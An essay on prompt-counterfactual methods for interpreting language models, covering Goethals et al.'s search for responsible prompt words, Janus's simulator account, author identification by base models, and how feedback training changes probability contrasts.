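Changing "performed" to "left" changes the sentence's possible structure, but it also brings in everything else the model has learned about the two verbs. Editing the model's activations keeps every word the same, so the words in the prompt can't explain the difference. An edit can also show which layers matter, and that information a probe can read affects the prediction. But the edited activations may be unlike any that a real sentence would produce, or may differ in ways the probe doesn't measure. Outside users of GPT-3 were also never able to edit its activations.

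### Searching for the words responsible

The vase comparison starts with an edit to the prompt and measures its effect. In *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026) start with a property of the output, such as toxicity, and search for the parts of the prompt responsible for it. They generate several outputs from a prompt and score them with a separate classifier. If the score is above a chosen threshold, the program replaces each word in turn with underscores and generates new outputs. Any word whose removal brings the score below the threshold counts as an explanation. The program then tries combinations of the remaining words, smallest first, and stops after five explanations or 60 seconds.

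Because this approach uses sampled text, it works on models that don't reveal their probabilities and can detect properties that no single token expresses. But it takes far more computation. For a ten-word headline, a first pass with ten samples each for the original and ten altered copies takes 110 generated texts, while reading their next-token distributions would take 11 runs.

One of the three case studies had Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 1B continue news headlines, and a classifier labelled the results as left, centre or right. The headline "RFK Jr. challenges Trump to debate after 'Democrat plant' accusation" led to right-leaning text in eight out of ten runs on both models. For OLMo, replacing "Trump" with underscores lowered this to zero, but replacing "to" also lowered it, to one. A drop that large is unlikely to be chance if the true rate was near eight in ten. Since five of the ten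 words each had a similar effect, the underscores themselves may have made the headline read like a different kind of text. Replacing "to" with another neutral word would help test this.

The results across many headlines are stronger. Goethals and colleagues took the 20 words that appeared most often in explanations relative to their frequency in the prompts, then picked the 100 unused headlines that contained the most of these words. OLMo's continuations leaned right 49.8 per cent of the time for these headlines, compared with 38.3 per cent for 100 random ones. When the researchers replaced the words with synonyms, such as "Israeli prime minister" for "Netanyahu", the figure fell to 31.4 per cent. The subject of each headline stayed roughly the same, so the wording seems to have mattered.

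The other two case studies give weaker support. In the toxicity study, 3.0 per cent of OLMo's outputs were toxic when the researchers built new prompts around words from the explanations, compared with 2.3 per cent when they used words drawn at random from the prompts that had most often produced toxic text. If each figure comes from 100 outputs, the difference could easily be due to chance. In the study of negative sentiment in stories, the program masked whole sentences. Paraphrasing the sentences it identified reduced the average score from 0.39 to 0.28, while paraphrasing randomly chosen sentences reduced it to 0.31. Most of the improvement therefore came from paraphrasing any sentence, although in nearly a third of cases the randomly chosen sentence was also in the explanation.

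If a model's text leans the same way regardless of the prompt, the search will find no edit that brings the score below the threshold. Goethals and colleagues point out that this result is also informative, because it suggests that the lean comes from the model and not from the prompt's wording.

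## How the technique relates to Janus's simulator account

Changing a prompt can alter what is likely to happen next in a story, or what kind of story it seems to be. In their 2021 paper on the multiverse view of language models, Reynolds and McDonell distinguished dynamic multiplicity, which is uncertainty about what happens next in a given situation, from interpretational multiplicity, which is uncertainty about which situation the text describes. Janus's blog presents the same multiverse framework, which "Language models are multiverse generators" calls an analogy and a "playful metaphysical frame".

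The paper gives no formula for the distinction and doesn't describe comparing altered prompts, but the two kinds of uncertainty match the two factors in a standard equation:

P(t | c) = Σ P(z | c) × P(t | c, z)

The sum runs over every situation z that the prompt c might describe. The first factor is the weight of each situation, and the second is the probability of token t if that situation is the right one. The *Preface to Simulacra and Simulation* similarly says that a prompt rarely contains enough information to identify the process that wrote it, so the model simulates a "weighted superposition" of many possible processes.

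The prompt "The vase fell off the shelf in the empty room. Something had" could come from an accident report or a ghost story. The table gives invented probabilities for "pushed" as the next word, before and after two edits to the prompt.

| Setting in the prompt | Weight of accident report | "pushed" in accident report | Weight of ghost story | "pushed" in ghost story | "pushed" overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
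| empty room | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.029 |
| empty crypt | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.143 |
| crowded storeroom | 0.9 | 0.137 | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.143 |

Changing the setting to a crypt makes "pushed" about five times as likely because the text is then probably a ghost story. Changing it to a storeroom has the same effect, but the text is still probably an accident report, and "pushed" becomes more likely because other things on a crowded shelf could push a vase. The last column alone doesn't show this difference.

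Measuring more tokens can help show whether an edit changed only the weights. If it did, the same shift in weight determines the change in every token's probability. The crypt moves 0.6 of the weight from accident reports to ghost stories, so each token's probability should change by 0.6 times the difference between its probabilities in the two. If "come" (as in "come loose") has probability 0.30 in accident reports and 0.05 in ghost stories, it should fall by 0.15, from 0.275 to 0.125. A very different result would mean that the edit had also changed token probabilities within at least one of the situations.

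This check requires the probabilities for each kind of text. A user could estimate them by putting "Insurance claim" or "A ghost story" at the top of the prompt, if the heading determines the situation and has no other effect. The weights are easier to estimate. A user can get a rough answer by adding "This passage comes from a" to the end of the text and comparing the probabilities of "ghost" and "report".

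The formula works for any list of situations the user chooses. Splitting ghost stories into comic and frightening ones would turn some of the dynamic uncertainty into interpretational uncertainty without changing any predictions. A good fit therefore doesn't show that the model stores these weights.

### The simulator and what it simulates

Janus published "Simulators" in September 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Janus Simulators*. Until then, writers on AI safety had mostly imagined advanced AI as an agent that pursues goals, an oracle that answers questions or a genie that carries out commands. Janus argued that a base model like GPT-3 is instead a simulator, a rule for extending text one token at a time. Janus called the people and processes that appear in the text "simulacra".

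The essay compares the model to the laws of physics. A failed exam reflects the student's knowledge, even though physics governed every movement of the student's pen. Similarly, a wrong answer may reflect the character or document GPT-3 was continuing rather than the model's ability. In Janus's list-sorting tests, GPT-3's accuracy on five-number lists was 28 per cent after a plain description of the task, 50 per cent after ten solved examples and 76 per cent after the Python-style prompt, which contained no extra information about how to sort.

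A probability contrast can mislead in the same way. Suppose the model gives "Canberra" a lower probability as the capital of Australia when the speaker changes from a professor to a toddler. The model has the same information about Australia in both runs, but it predicts that a toddler is less likely to know the answer.

"Simulators" also treats GPT's input as partial evidence about a scene, whereas a physical law acts on a complete state. A counterfactual prompt can therefore change more than the scene. Moving a real vase over a pillow changes where it lands without changing the observer, but writing "pillow" in the prompt also changes the evidence about who is telling the story and why they mentioned a pillow. Some of the difference in token probabilities may come from this change in evidence about the narrator.

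The connection between the technique and the simulator account is an interpretation. "Simulators" doesn't discuss comparing token probabilities across altered prompts. The closest it comes is a footnote listing prompt changes that raised accuracy, including one that only capitalized the correct answers. Janus traced some of the essay's ideas to a different activity, writing *Language Ex Machina* with a model. Its introduction says that generating the text's many branches helped form ideas central to the "Simulators" series.

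A later seminar on Janus's theory produced a more formal account, which does cover small changes to a prompt. Jan K, who wrote up the seminar, borrows the Lyapunov exponent from dynamical systems theory. If two prompts start a small distance d apart in meaning, their continuations are roughly d × e^(λn) apart after n tokens, where λ is the exponent. If d = 0.01, the distance after 30 tokens grows to 0.20 when λ = 0.1 and shrinks to 0.0005 when λ = −0.1.

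A news broadcast that opens with "Good evening, this is the 9 o'clock" should have a lower exponent than a story generated from a random seed, because almost any version of the opening leads to the news. The next-token contrast measures only the first step of this process. Measuring these distances would require a reliable way to score similarity of meaning. Jan K describes the work as exploratory.

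### Identifying an author

Janus later ran a test that comes close to measuring P(z | c) directly, with the author of a text as the unknown situation. In *All of janus's Comments + Replies*, Janus reports giving GPT-4's base model two forum comments, each followed by "- comment by", and reading the probabilities of the next token. One comment was by the pseudonymous writer Gwern and the other by the AI researcher Beth Barnes. The model gave Gwern's name a probability of about 92 per cent after Gwern's comment, and Barnes's name about 6 per cent after hers.

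Six per cent is a low probability, but the first token of Barnes's name was 1,098 times as likely after her own comment as after Gwern's, a contrast of 7.0 nats. The main token for Gwern's name was only 35 times as likely after Gwern's comment as after Barnes's, or 3.6 nats, because it already had a probability of about 2.4 per cent after Barnes's. The odds of one name against the other therefore differed by a factor of about 39,000 between the two prompts. For davinci-002, a weaker base model that gave both names low probabilities, the factor was about 17, but the contrasts still indicated the right authors.

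The whole comment changed between the prompts, so the result doesn't show whether style, subject or opinions identified the author. Gwern was also an easy case, with more than 11,000 comments on LessWrong according to a reply by Jacob Pfau. Pfau also described a broader test of GPT-3 on new tweets from random accounts with over 10,000 followers. GPT-3's top three guesses included the right author at least 10 per cent of the time. After roughly correcting for tweets that named their author or the author's organization, Pfau estimated the accuracy at about 10 per cent.

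Janus and others also found GPT-4's base model more sensitive to small changes in a prompt than code-davinci-002, the GPT-3.5 base model. Once a prompt had implied something, adding contradictory evidence often didn't change the model's direction. Gwern suggested that a model trained on more and better text would draw stronger conclusions from small details, including ones the user hadn't noticed. These are impressions unsupported by measurements, but if they are right, an edit meant to be harmless could shift the probabilities more in a stronger model, making control edits more important.

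People now call this ability "truesight". The *‘truesight (stylometry)’ directory* on Gwern's website lists several reports from 2026. In one, by Piper, identifying the author took 150 words of text, according to the title. According to others, Claude Opus 4.7 could identify Linch and Olli Järviniemi. People who publish such tests tend to have a lot of writing online, so the results may not apply to someone who rarely posts.

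### Is "simulator" a useful description?

One reader of Janus's blog objected that the multiverse idea would fit a chess engine just as well, because a formula can turn the engine's move scores into probabilities, and repeating this produces a branching tree. The reader is right about the tree, which any program that makes repeated uncertain choices will produce. But a chess engine faces no interpretational uncertainty about the position, because the whole board is visible. A poker program does have to consider hidden cards, so this kind of uncertainty isn't unique to language models, but a base model has to infer a wider range of things, such as who is writing and for what purpose.

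A defender of "Simulators" argued that AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, wouldn't continue in Magnus Carlsen's style if given the first 20 moves of one of his games, because its training rewarded winning. A model trained to predict game records could. Janus trained a 2.7-billion-parameter GPT on such records, and it played short games at a rating of about 1,800, but in long games it began to make moves that looked like nonsense. If a model's training records include players' ratings, changing a rating in the prompt would test whether the model uses it to predict how well someone will play.

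Another critic argued that "simulator" wrongly suggests that the model works by replaying the process that produced a text. The critic's example was a document that gives a hash, a string computed from another text, before giving the text itself. The writer started with the text and computed the hash, a step that is practically impossible to reverse. The model is given the hash first, so imitating the writer's steps in order won't help it predict the text. On this view, "predictor" describes the training accurately, while "simulator" adds a doubtful claim about how the model works.

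Janus replied that predictors are simulators once they have a sampling loop, and called it a "misapprehension" to treat the two as alternatives. In this sense, the simulation is the text as it grows token by token, regardless of how the model computes each prediction. This answers the objection about the model's inner workings but leaves the theory with less content. Janus has accepted something close to this, writing that "Simulators" mostly makes obvious points and gives people words for them.

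Describing GPT-3 as a "predictor" is enough for comparing altered prompts. Comparing next-token probabilities takes one run on each prompt and no sampling loop, so it doesn't involve a simulation by Janus's definition. The simulator idea is useful for interpreting the difference, as a reminder to ask whose knowledge or behaviour the model was predicting.

### How assistant training changes the probabilities

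In "Simulators", Janus listed the effect of human-feedback training on a model's behaviour as an open question. According to the later version of the *Preface*, this training rewarded models for keeping a stable personality, which undermined some of Janus's earlier ideas. Janus's recent work has focused mainly on the personalities and welfare of chat models.

A common idealization shows what happens to a probability contrast. Suppose training maximizes the rating of each reply, minus a penalty of strength β for moving away from the base model. For one-token replies, the trained model's probabilities are then

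Q(t | c) ∝ P(t | c) × exp(r(c, t) / β)

where P is the base model's probability and r is the rating. The log-odds of "broken" against "fine" change by the difference between their ratings, divided by β. If that difference is the same for the tile floor and the pillow, it cancels, and the contrast stays at 3.4 nats even though all the probabilities have changed. But raters may prefer "broken" after the tile floor and "fine" after the pillow. If each preference is worth 1 nat, the contrast grows to 5.4, and the user can't tell from that figure how much of it came from the ratings. Longer replies complicate this further, because a token can gain probability from the rating of everything that follows it.

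Gwern wrote that training on human feedback seemed to distort or flatten the scores behind a model's probabilities. Yet the assistant that nearly always chose 63 as its random number had become less varied, and guesses about who wrote a text show a similar narrowing. For Barnes's comment, ChatGPT suggested more famous people, such as Sam Altman, while the base model had given Barnes a probability of 6 per cent. ChatGPT did better with Gwern's comment. One user got the right name from the public GPT-4 in all ten tries, though a model that was right only three-quarters of the time would do that about once in every 18 sets of ten.

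More recent results suggest that assistants keep much of the underlying information. Claude Opus 4.7, an assistant, reportedly identified writers in 2026, and Pasternak's probability comparisons beat chance in every assistant tested. Neither result shows that an assistant's probabilities still work as forecasts of how a document would continue.

If an open model is released in both base and assistant versions, a user can run the same pair of prompts on each. Under the idealization above, subtracting the base model's log-odds contrast from the assistant's leaves only the part due to the ratings. Both versions should receive the same text, because chat software normally adds markers around a user's message, and these would be another edit to the prompt.
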